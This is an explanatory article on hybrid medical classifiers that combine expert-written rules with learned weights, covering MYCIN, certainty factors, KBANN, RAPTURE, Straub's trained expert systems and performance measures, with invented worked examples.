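# Medical classifiers that combine expert-written rules with learned weights, compared with neural networks and random forests

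## Expert rules, learned weights and the models they are compared with

A medical classifier is a program that uses facts such as age, symptoms and laboratory results to sort patients into groups, usually those who have a disease and those who do not. There are two broad kinds. An expert system, the older kind, applies if-then rules supplied by doctors. A machine-learned model is built from records of past patients with confirmed diagnoses, using a training procedure that adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs come close to those diagnoses.

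In a hybrid classifier, experts write or approve the rules, and the weights are learned from patient data. A weight is a number that sets how much a rule, or a condition inside a rule, counts towards the conclusion. Designers of these classifiers hope to come close to the accuracy of neural networks and random forests, two common kinds of learned model, while keeping reasoning that a clinician can read.

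### One patient, four models

*Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds one of its diabetes classifiers around the rule that diabetes is likely if both blood glucose and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) are high. The example patient here is a 52-year-old woman with a BMI of 29 and a blood glucose of 165 mg/dL two hours after a test drink of sugar. She and the numbers in the models below are invented.

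A plain rule needs a threshold for each condition. Suppose an expert counts glucose above 140 and BMI above 30 as high. The woman meets the first condition and narrowly misses the second. The rule requires both, so it does not apply, and a program with no other rule classifies her as free of diabetes.

A rule with weights works with degrees instead of yes and no. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. Let glucose be high to the degree σ((165 − 140)/10) = 0.92, and BMI to the degree σ((29 − 30)/2) = 0.38. With condition weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a rule weight of 0.8, her score is

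0.8 × (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.38) = 0.61.

With a threshold of 0.5, the program now reports diabetes. The weighted sum is looser than the expert's "and", since a very high glucose alone could produce a score of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Lu and colleagues restrict the weights in their formula so that "and" keeps roughly its logical meaning.

The three weights can start as guesses, which gradient descent then corrects. Suppose later tests show that the woman does have diabetes, so the right output was 1. The squared error is (1 − score)². Calculus gives the slope of this error for each weight, which is how fast the error changes when only that weight changes. For the rule weight, the slope is −2 × (1 − 0.606) × 0.758 = −0.60. The minus sign means a larger weight gives a smaller error. A step of one tenth of the slope moves the rule weight from 0.80 to 0.86 and the score from 0.61 to 0.65. Training repeats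 such steps many times for every weight, over all the patients.

A small neural network uses the same two measurements but no rule. It first rescales them, here to x₁ = (165 − 120)/30 = 1.5 and x₂ = (29 − 32)/6 = −0.5. Two units in a middle layer each take a weighted sum and pass it through the sigmoid, and a last unit does the same with their outputs:

h₁ = σ(1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.5) = 0.71

h₂ = σ(−0.6x₁ + 1.4x₂ + 0.3) = 0.21

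score = σ(2.0h₁ − 1.5h₂ − 0.6) = 0.62

Gradient descent sets all nine numbers, usually from random starting values. Nobody decided what h₁ or h₂ should stand for.

A random forest consists of decision trees, each a short series of tests with thresholds taken from data. Deist, Dankers and colleagues (2018) explain in *Machine learning algorithms for outcome prediction in (chemo)radiotherapy* that the trees differ because each is grown from a random subsample of the patients, with the available measurements also varied at random. Suppose three trees classify the same patient. The first tests only whether glucose exceeds 150, and votes for diabetes. The second tests whether age exceeds 45 and then whether glucose exceeds 130, and also votes for diabetes. The third tests whether BMI exceeds 33, and votes against. The forest predicts diabetes by two votes to one.

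| Model | What a person wrote | What came from data | Result for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | The rule and both thresholds | Nothing | No diabetes |
| Rule with weights | The rule, both thresholds, and how steeply the degrees rise | Two condition weights and the rule weight | Diabetes (0.61) |
| Neural network | The choice of measurements and the number of units | All nine weights | Diabetes (0.62) |
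| Random forest | The choice of measurements and the number of trees | The questions, their order and their thresholds | Diabetes (2 of 3 votes) |

### MYCIN and the trouble with fixed rules

The standard historical example of a medical expert system is MYCIN, which a Stanford University group developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the group's work in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides the program into a store of medical knowledge, mostly rules, and an inference engine that applies them. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

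The original system had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives one of them in full. If an organism's identity is uncertain and it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The rule has a strength of 0.8. The group called these strengths certainty factors. They ranged from −1 to 1, and the experts chose most of them by judgement.

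*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared prescriptions from MYCIN and Stanford doctors for ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five faculty specialists, the best of whom reached 62.5%. Yu, Fagan and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number.

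Even so, no hospital used MYCIN in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, gives mostly practical reasons. A consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour, and doctors had to type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN's lack of use is therefore weak evidence against hand-written rules. The case against leaving the rules fixed rests on narrower problems, which the group also documented.

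Rigid cut-offs are the most visible problem. The plain rule gives the woman one answer at a BMI of 29 and the opposite answer at 31, though her risk has hardly changed. MYCIN also had a cut-off, treating a condition as unknown unless the evidence for it exceeded 0.2. Two rules that each supported *Streptococcus* at 0.1, for instance, were not enough to put it on the list of possible organisms. The book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concedes that the value was arbitrary and that rule authors sometimes chose the strengths of their rules with it in mind.

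The strengths were often guesses. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints 1976 messages in which members of the group argue over whether anyone could explain the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. One member, Jan Aikins, passed on a Stanford professor's warning that specialists elsewhere would probably reject any numbers agreed on at Stanford.

An experiment from 1979 suggests that this mattered less than it sounds. William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding every strength. When they rounded to multiples of 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, it stayed the same in seven, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One drug often covers many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same even when the list changed. An error in the list would matter more in a classifier whose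 output is the diagnosis itself. Rounding also keeps each number near the expert's original guess, so the experiment tested how precise the guesses had to be, not whether they were right.

The biggest problem was maintaining the rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls turning experts' knowledge into rules the "critical bottleneck" in building such systems. Within five years of the end of active work on MYCIN, new antibiotics had left its rules badly out of date. Later systems for general medicine were little easier to maintain. In *Learning from the experts*, Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018) report that adding a single disease takes weeks of work by physicians who also know the system.

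### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Learning from records removes much of that labour, but a learned model is only as good as its data, and Ravuri and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to put existing medical knowledge into one. A learned model can also be hard to check. In the small neural network above, raising the woman's BMI from 29 to 32 lowers her score slightly, from 0.62 to 0.61. No doctor would write such a rule, and few readers would spot it among the nine weights. In the weighted rule, a higher BMI cannot lower the score as long as the weights stay positive.

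Doctors wanted to see a program's reasoning before today's learned models existed. In a 1980 survey by the Stanford group, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for a medical advice program. Many of the respondents had come to a tutorial on artificial intelligence, so they were not a representative sample of the profession. The group also had a legal reason to want explanations, since doctors are not supposed to prescribe a drug without understanding why it is appropriate.

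A readable model meets this wish directly, because the explanation is the steps that produced the output. When MYCIN asked for a fact, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used it, and type WHY again to see the rule behind that one. For the weighted rule, the explanation is the arithmetic that gave 0.61.

A post-hoc explanation is produced by applying a separate procedure to a finished model. An analyst could lower the woman's glucose to 120 in the neural network's input, see the score drop from 0.62 to 0.35, and report that glucose mattered most. This is useful, but it shows how the score responds to one change, not how the network combined the measurements. The explanation might also change if the analyst used another test.

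Readability also depends on size. Deist and colleagues call a decision tree easy to interpret while it stays shallow, and a forest of many trees difficult. A paragraph can describe three trees but not several hundred. A model can also show a readable step without justifying it. MYCIN could display a rule but not the physiology behind it, and a learned weight of 0.86 has no medical rationale and was chosen only because it reduced error on past patients.

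### Measuring performance

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 patients one of four scores, and doctors then establish who has diabetes.

| Score | Patients | With diabetes | Without diabetes | Share with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

With a decision cut-off of 0.5, the program flags the 30 patients in the top two rows.

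- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly: 24 flagged patients with diabetes plus 54 unflagged patients without it, or 78%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags: 24 of 40, or 60%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 24 of 30, or 80%.

Moving the cut-off to 0.2 raises sensitivity to 90% but cuts precision to 60% and accuracy to 72%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless follow-up test. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that medical reasons of this kind should determine the cut-off, rather than a search for the best statistic. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so a program that declared all 100 patients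 healthy would have an accuracy of 60%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. Pairing each of the 40 patients with diabetes with each of the 60 without gives 2,400 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the patient with diabetes has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied. The total here is 1,995, so the AUROC is 1,995/2,400 = 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though every patient would then seem to be at almost no risk.

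Calibration measures how closely the scores match the share of patients who had diabetes. The scores in the top and bottom rows match well, but 75% of patients with a score of 0.6 had diabetes. The scores add up to 34 expected cases, but there were 40.

These figures mean little if they come from the patients used in training, because a flexible model can memorise those patients' peculiarities. The simplest remedy is a held-out test set. Lu and colleagues trained on a random 80% of their patients and tested on the other 20%. With 100 patients, this split would leave 20 for testing, and one changed classification would move accuracy by five percentage points.

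Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data than a single split into training and test patients. In fivefold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each group has been tested once. Deist and colleagues ran a second cross-validation inside each training part to choose settings such as the size of the neural network, so that the test patients had no influence on that choice. They repeated the procedure 100 times with new random divisions. Both methods draw the test patients from the same population as the training patients. External validation, which uses patients from another place, period or type of clinic, is a harder test and a better guide to how a model would perform in a hospital that adopts it.

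### What learning may change

Training a hybrid classifier may alter its weights, its thresholds or the rules themselves, and the experts keep less control with each.

If training changes only the weights, every rule still reads as the expert wrote it. The weight of the woman's rule rose from 0.80 to 0.86, for example, but its wording stayed the same. Even then, the expert does not have full control, because a rule whose weight falls close to zero has almost no effect on the classification.

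Lu and colleagues let training set both the weights and the thresholds inside rules that people had written. Learned thresholds change what the words in a rule mean. If training lowers the BMI threshold from 30 to 28.5, the woman satisfies even the plain rule, but "high BMI" no longer matches her doctor's definition.

If training can change the rules themselves, it might drop the BMI condition or propose a new rule that combines age and glucose. The expert then reviews rules instead of writing them. MYCIN's developers never tried this, partly because they lacked the resources. They also saw a technical obstacle, because it is hard to tell which rule is at fault when several rules link a patient's data to a wrong conclusion.

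Gradient descent solves that problem for weights and thresholds by calculating a slope for each number through the whole chain of rules. This works only if small changes in a number produce small changes in the output, which is not the case for a plain rule. Lowering the BMI threshold from 30 to 29.5 doesn't change the diagnosis of a woman whose BMI is 29, but lowering it to 28.9 reverses it.

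## Turning a medical rule base into a network that can be trained

Gradient descent needs an unbroken chain of calculations from the patient's data to the diagnosis, and a rule base can supply one. Each fact becomes a node, and each rule becomes a connection from the facts it needs to the conclusion it supports, with the rule's strength as the connection's weight. The result has the form of a neural network, except that every node has a name and every connection has a medical meaning. When the program gets a diagnosis wrong, back-propagation, the standard way of calculating slopes in a layered network, can pass the error backwards through the rules to determine how much to change each one.

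Fu (2013) tested this idea in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, which dates from about 1988 and went online in 2013. The test used rules for diagnosing jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by too much of the pigment bilirubin. Earlier tools for repairing rule bases, such as TEIRESIAS, relied on experts to find the faulty rule. Fu argued that no expert can track all the interactions between rules in a large rule base.

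### Certainty factors and overlapping rules

MYCIN's certainty factors came with a formula for combining evidence. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the belief in that conclusion is

a + b − ab.

Strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore combine to 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76. The first rule leaves belief 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes four tenths of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1. Mahoney and Mooney (1994), in *Comparing Methods for Refining Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases*, explain that when a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program multiplies the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's strength. Conditions believed to 0.9 and 0.5 and a rule strength of 0.8 give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

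The combining formula is correct only if the two rules rest on independent evidence. Suppose dark urine supports a blocked bile duct with strength 0.6, and bilirubin in the urine supports it with strength 0.4. (The numbers in this and the other small examples below are invented.) Bilirubin darkens the urine, so the second finding adds almost nothing to the first. The belief should stay near 0.6, but the formula gives 0.76.

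An expert could correct for this by lowering the strengths. If the two findings always occurred together, 0.37 for each would give a total of about 0.6. But no expert asked about dark urine alone would answer 0.37, and the right correction depends on every other rule for the same conclusion. Fu points out that experts may know how strong each rule is by itself and still be unable to set strengths that work together. They also know more about how findings relate to final diagnoses than about the intermediate concepts that a rule base puts between them.

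### Passing the error back

Training makes the correction from cases instead. Fu's procedure changes each weight by

learning rate × (right belief − program's belief) × slope,

where the slope is that of the belief, not of the error. In the urine example, the right belief is 0.6 and the program's is 0.76, a difference of −0.16. The slope for the first rule is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and for the second it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the strengths fall from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.40 to 0.37, and the combined belief falls to 0.72. More steps bring it closer to 0.6.

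The training data don't include correct beliefs for intermediate concepts, so their errors have to be calculated from the errors in the diagnoses they support. Suppose "blocked bile duct" supports gallstones with weight 0.8 and pancreatic cancer with weight 0.5. For one patient, belief in gallstones should have been 0.3 higher and belief in cancer 0.1 lower. The error for "blocked bile duct" is the weighted sum 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19. Because the error is positive, the belief in a blockage was too low, and training strengthens the rules that lead to it.

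The original rules did not quite fit this method. When a program uses only the lowest certainty among several conditions, small changes in the others have no effect, so their slopes are zero, and at an exact tie there is no single slope. Fu therefore replaced "and" with multiplication and "or" with summation. Two conditions with certainties of 0.9 and 0.5, joined by "and", now give 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the network only approximates the rule base.

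After training, Fu deleted every rule whose strength had fallen below 0.2, MYCIN's cutoff for ignoring evidence. A rule's contribution is its strength multiplied by a belief of at most 1, so a rule weaker than 0.2 always contributes less than 0.2. Deleting it changes nothing, provided the program sets each contribution below the cutoff to zero before combining it with others. Otherwise, two rules of strength 0.15 could combine to 0.28, which is above the cutoff.

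A wrong diagnosis can also come from wrong data, such as a mistaken laboratory result. Fu gave each recorded finding an adjustable link to a second node that stood for the true finding. The procedure then trains the network three times, first changing only these data links, then only the rules, then both. If changing the data links removes the error but changing the rules does not, the data are suspect. If either change removes the error, an expert has to decide whether the data or the rules are wrong.

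### Fu's jaundice study

Fu's rule base had 50 rules that linked 20 clinical attributes to 5 final hypotheses, partly through 3 intermediate ones. Fu collected 20 cases that these rules diagnosed correctly, then ran ten experiments. In each, Fu added one to ten wrong rules, which a medical expert had written to contradict medical knowledge. No two experiments shared a wrong rule. Fu then measured accuracy on the 20 cases, trained the network on those cases, deleted the weak rules and measured accuracy again.

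| Wrong rules added | Wrong rules left | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 7 | 2 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 2 | 70% | 95% |
| 9 | 2 | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| Average: 5.5 | 1.1 | 78.5% | 95.5% |

(Fu's paper prints 1.9 as the average number of wrong rules left, but its ten rows average 1.1.)

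Training removed 44 of the 55 wrong rules and none of the 50 original ones. This is good evidence that back-propagation can find faulty rules even when several act at once, which MYCIN's developers had been unable to do.

The 95.5% result is weak evidence about diagnosis because the 20 training cases were also the test cases, so it doesn't measure performance on new patients. Fu had also chosen cases that the original rules got right, so removing the added rules and changing nothing else would have given a perfect score. Real rule bases seldom have such a complete fix. Their faults are also likely to be subtler than rules that contradict medical knowledge, such as a rule strength that is slightly too high.

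### Knowledge-based artificial neural networks

Fu adapted back-propagation to a rule base. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin instead translated the rules into an ordinary neural network, which any standard training method could then adjust. They call the method KBANN in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994).

Each unit in such a network subtracts a number called the bias from its weighted sum before applying the sigmoid. The bias works as a hurdle, since the output is above 0.5 only when the weighted sum exceeds it. The translation sets the starting values as follows:

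- Every condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and every condition that must be false gets −ω. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well.
- An "and" rule with P conditions that must be true gets a bias of (P − ½)ω, just below the sum when all of them hold.
- An "or" gets a bias of ω/2, which a single true condition is enough to exceed.

For the earlier diabetes rule, which requires both high glucose and high BMI, the weights are 4 and 4, and the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. If the rule required at least one of the two, the weights would be the same and the bias would be 2.

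| Conditions that hold | Output with "and" | Output with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Before training, the network gives the same classifications as the rules. An extra step is needed when several rules lead to the same conclusion. If one rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7, linking all seven directly to the conclusion would let a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, even though that mixture satisfies neither rule. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own unit and joining those units with an "or".

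For the 52-year-old woman from the earlier example, whose glucose is high to degree 0.92 and whose BMI is high to degree 0.38, the "and" unit outputs σ(4 × 0.92 + 4 × 0.38 − 6) = 0.31, and so misses her diabetes. One training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the glucose weight from 4 to 4.63 and the BMI weight from 4 to 4.26, and lowers the subtracted bias from 6 to 5.31. Her score rises to 0.64.

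That step also changed what the rule means. A patient with definitely high glucose and normal BMI used to score 0.12 and now scores 0.34. If more training brought the bias below the glucose weight, high glucose alone would be enough for a diagnosis, even though the unit would still be labeled "high glucose and high BMI".

Starting from rules made training harder because the network begins with confident outputs, and a confidently wrong unit hardly changes under the usual squared error. If the output is 0.02 and the right answer is 1, the sigmoid is so flat that the error's slope is only about 0.02. Towell and Shavlik switched to the cross-entropy error, which has a slope of about 0.98 in this case.

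Finally, the translation lets the network learn relationships that the rules leave out. It adds inputs for measurements that an expert thinks relevant but the rules do not mention, such as the woman's age. It also links every unit to all the units in the layer above, giving the new links weights close to zero. These links have no noticeable effect at first, but training can strengthen them.

### The DNA-promoter test

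The best-known test of KBANN comes from molecular biology rather than medicine. The task is to decide whether a sequence of 57 DNA letters contains a promoter, a short stretch of DNA just before a gene where the enzyme that copies the gene attaches. Fourteen rules, taken from the biological literature, list letters that should appear at particular positions. The data consist of 53 sequences with promoters and 53 without. The rules alone were too strict to recognise any of the promoters, so their accuracy was 50%.

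Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier published the original test in 1990. They trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 106. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* lists the errors:

- KBANN: 4
- An ordinary neural network: 8
- A biologist's published method: 12
- Nearest neighbour, which copies the answer from the most similar known sequences: 13
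- A single decision tree: 19

Random forests did not yet exist.

With so few sequences, the gap between KBANN and the ordinary network is only four errors. The later article by Towell and Shavlik gives more evidence that the rules helped. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 sequences to come within five points of its error rate with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. Networks with the same layout but random starting weights did worse than KBANN, so the layout alone did not account for the rules' benefit.

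This advantage shrank as the training set grew. In a second DNA task, which had 3,190 examples and sparser rules, KBANN again led on small training sets but ended two percentage points behind the ordinary network on the largest. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a better solution. If the same is true of medical data, starting from rules should help most with rare diseases and in small clinics.

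Towell and Shavlik also deliberately introduced errors into the promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even when they added one for every two original conditions. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of what it should, did much more harm. With 30% of the conditions reversed, KBANN did worse than the ordinary network, which had no rules. An expert who is unsure whether a finding matters can therefore include it fairly safely, but including a condition that is the reverse of the correct one can do more harm than leaving it out.

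It is less clear how much of the accuracy came from training thousands of weights. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, removed one poorly supported group of rules and let each remaining rule apply when all but two of its conditions held. Without any training, the modified rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly (93.4%). That figure is too favourable, because Ortega picked "all but two" by looking at the same 106 sequences. But when a simple program chose the number of conditions that could fail using 85 training sequences, accuracy on the other 21 still averaged 92.5%. KBANN had the same accuracy after training on 80 sequences. Most of the useful information was already in the rules, and the main thing left to learn was how strictly to apply them.

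### Reading the rules back out

A trained KBANN network no longer looks like a rule base. The promoter network, for example, was built from 14 rules and has about 3,000 links. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) introduces a way to turn such a network back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold".

For each unit, the method groups incoming links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It drops groups that cannot affect the outcome, retrains only the biases, and writes what is left as a rule. Suppose a unit has three links with a weight of 6.1, four with a weight of 1.1, and a bias of 11. Two strong links add up to 12.2, which exceeds the bias, but one strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5. The weak links therefore never affect the outcome, and the rule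 is "at least 2 of these 3 conditions".

The extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on new sequences. In the promoter task, they were clearly more accurate than rules from programs that edited the rules directly. Towell and Shavlik admit that some of the extracted rules are "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than 3,000 links.

The units' names may be misleading after training. The method assumes that training preserves each unit's meaning, so that the unit for "high glucose and high BMI" can keep its label. Towell and Shavlik found this usually true in the networks they examined, but the training procedure does not guarantee it.

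Extracted rules are a readable model only if they replace the network. If the network still makes the decisions, the rules are a post-hoc explanation of it, which can be wrong. In the second DNA task, the extracted rules matched the network's answer on 93% of the training examples, but only 31% of the time when the network was wrong. They would therefore be a poor guide for a doctor trying to understand why the network made a particular mistake.

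### Other ways to combine rules and weights

*Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993) introduced RAPTURE, a program that needs no extraction step. It keeps the certainty-factor formula inside the network, so each trained weight is still the strength of a rule. It also keeps the original "and", which takes the certainty of the least certain condition. This calculation has no single slope when two conditions tie exactly, but Mahoney and Mooney report that such a tie had never come up in practice, so Fu's replacement of "and" with multiplication was probably unnecessary.

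RAPTURE also adds rules sparingly. It first adjusts the existing strengths and deletes rules that fall below 0.01. If it still misclassifies some training cases, it looks for the finding that best separates them from the cases it confuses them with, adds that finding as a new rule with a strength of 0.1, and trains again.

Mahoney and Mooney tested this on 115 patients, using a version of MYCIN's rule base with 137 rules, ten diseases and 264 possible findings. They compared RAPTURE with a variant that, like KBANN, added all the weak links at the start, and averaged accuracy on patients kept out of training over 20 trials. RAPTURE was significantly more accurate once it had at least 60 training patients, though neither version exceeded 80%. With 100 training patients, RAPTURE took about 31 minutes to train, while the variant took slightly more than two hours and produced a much larger rule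 base. Unlike Fu's experiments, this one tested new patients with a rule base that doctors had helped to build.

Stephen Gallant's *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987) describes MACIE, a connectionist expert system program whose network learns its weights from examples, without expert-written rules. Like MYCIN, MACIE prompts for missing facts and justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although it stores no such rules. It also detects when a missing fact is irrelevant. In one example, one conclusion leads another by 7 points and the unknown facts could change the gap by at most 2, so MACIE rules out the weaker conclusion without requesting those facts.

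Gallant demonstrated MACIE mainly on an imaginary lemonade factory with unreliable gauges. The human knowledge came from a hand-written table of which faults affect which gauges, and a program used it to generate the training examples. MACIE scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always choosing the most common answer. Its explanations look like those of a hybrid classifier, but no expert has approved the rules in them.

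*A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations* (Wang, 2021) describes the neurule, a single rule with weights inside it. Each condition is true, false or unknown and has a weight called a "significance factor". A true condition adds its factor to a total, a false one subtracts it, and an unknown one adds nothing. For example, a neurule might conclude that a patient has a bone infection if the total is above zero. The total could start at −1.5, with factors of 3 for fever, 2 for bone pain and 1 for recent surgery. A patient with fever and bone pain would then score 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 if recent surgery is unknown, and 2.5 if there was none.

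Wang objects that the logic of a neurule is hard to see. In this one, fever without bone pain is enough for the diagnosis only if the patient has recently had surgery, but a reader has to work this out from the numbers.

### Whether training may add links

Designs that start from expert rules differ most in how they handle knowledge the expert left out. Fu allowed training to change the strengths of rules and delete rules, but not to create them. Creating rules would have required trial links from every finding to every intermediate concept, and from every intermediate concept to every diagnosis, which Fu considered feasible only in a small system. In the MYCIN data, just linking each of the 264 findings to each of the ten diseases would add 2,640 weights. With only 115 patients to train on, some of those links would probably grow strong by coincidence.

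New connections can also replace the old rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a system by Bruce Katz that speeds up its answers by adding connections that bypass the intermediate steps. The network soon stops resembling the rules it started from, and nobody can read its corrections as rules.

One compromise is to penalize departures from the expert's version. Towell and Shavlik propose adding a penalty to the error for every weight that moves away from its starting value. If a weight moves by d, the penalty is proportional to d²/(1 + d²), which is 0.5 for a move of 1 and 0.9 for a move of 3, and never reaches 1. A few large changes therefore incur a smaller total penalty than many moderate ones, which leaves more of the original rules intact. They did not use the penalty in the experiments of their 1994 article.

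The evidence does not support either allowing or forbidding new links for every rule base. Ortega found that new rules and conditions added almost nothing to accuracy on the promoter data, because the existing rules already contained what was needed. The MYCIN rule base, however, had no rules for primary brain tumour, one of its ten diseases, and changing the strengths of the other rules could not have supplied them. Some later expert systems forbid new links, which preserves the expert's reasoning but also leaves its omissions in place. New links can repair those omissions, but the network may then depart from what the expert wrote, so someone has to check whether its rules still mean what their names suggest.

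## Expert systems in which only the rule weights learn

In the gradient descent trained expert system of Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, a person draws the network of facts and rules, and training can change only the weights inside the rules, not add links. Straub (2021), in *Expert System Gradient Descent Style Training*, calls this "defensible" artificial intelligence because, before training starts, people can check that every route from the data to a conclusion makes sense. The design is not specific to medicine, and most tests of it have used simulated networks.

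### One training step

Every fact has a value from 0 to 1, which can stand for a probability or a degree, such as how high a patient's glucose is. Every rule takes exactly two facts and sets the value of a third. Milbrath, Rivard and Straub (2024), in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Gradient Descent-Trained Defensible Blackboard Architecture System*, give the formula:

output = w₁ × fact₁ + w₂ × fact₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

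The weights w₁ and w₂, which Straub calls rule weightings, are condition weights that set how much each fact counts inside the rule. The rule itself has no separate weight.

Suppose "high glucose" has a value of 0.9 and "high BMI" a value of 0.4, and a rule with equal weights combines them into "diabetes risk". The output is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the right answer for this patient is 0.80, training corrects the weights in four steps, which Straub (2021), in *Gradient descent training expert system*, sets out:

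1. Measure the relative error, which is the gap between the two values divided by the larger one. Here it is 0.15/0.80 = 0.1875.
2. Trace back from the conclusion to every rule that affects it. A rule's contribution is its own weight on the route to the conclusion, multiplied by the weights of all later rules on that route. If there are several routes, only the largest contribution counts.
3. Divide up the correction. Each rule gets (its contribution ÷ the sum of all contributions) × velocity × relative error. The velocity is a fraction that the user chooses, usually 0.1 in Straub's experiments.
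4. Shift that amount of weight from one input to the other. If the output was too low, the input with the higher value gains weight.

With only one rule, the share is 1 and the shift is 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.019. The glucose weight rises to 0.519, the BMI weight falls to 0.481, and the output rises to 0.659. The output comes within 0.01 of the right answer after 42 such steps, when the weights are about 0.78 for glucose and 0.22 for BMI.

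Suppose a second rule combines "diabetes risk" with "family history", again with equal weights, to reach the final conclusion. The second rule contributes 0.5 and the first contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the second gets two thirds of the correction and the first gets one third.

Straub's procedure is only loosely gradient descent, because it shifts the same amount of weight between two facts however close their values are. True gradient descent would barely change the weights of two facts with nearly equal values, since shifting weight between them hardly changes the output.

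The relative error also causes trouble if diagnoses are coded as 0 and 1. For a healthy patient, the right answer is 0, so the gap and the larger value both equal the output, and the relative error is 1. An almost correct output of 0.02 therefore leads to as large a correction as an output of 0.98. A designer would have to code "healthy" as a value above 0 or change the formula.

### The limits of averaging

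Because the two weights are never negative and add up to 1, a rule's output always lies between its inputs. If the lower input is a, the higher is b, and b has weight w, the output is a + w(b − a), which rises from a when w is 0 to b when w is 1. In the example, training could not produce a risk of 0.95, because the higher input is 0.9.

A single rule therefore cannot express some common kinds of medical reasoning:

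- **Strict "and".** If one required finding is present (1) and the other is absent (0), the output should be 0. Equal weights give 0.5. The only way to get 0 is to put all the weight on the absent finding, and then the rule ignores the other one.
- **Negation.** Raising an input can never lower the output. If a normal chest X-ray makes pneumonia less likely, someone has to enter the reversed fact, "abnormal chest X-ray".
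- **Mutual reinforcement.** MYCIN's formula combines support of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.76. Here the result cannot exceed 0.6.

Adding rules doesn't remove the limit, because a rule that averages the outputs of other rules still produces an average. When two rules set the same conclusion, the program keeps only the last value written. If a rule about fever sets "pneumonia" to 0.7 and a rule about cough then sets it to 0.3, the program reports 0.3.

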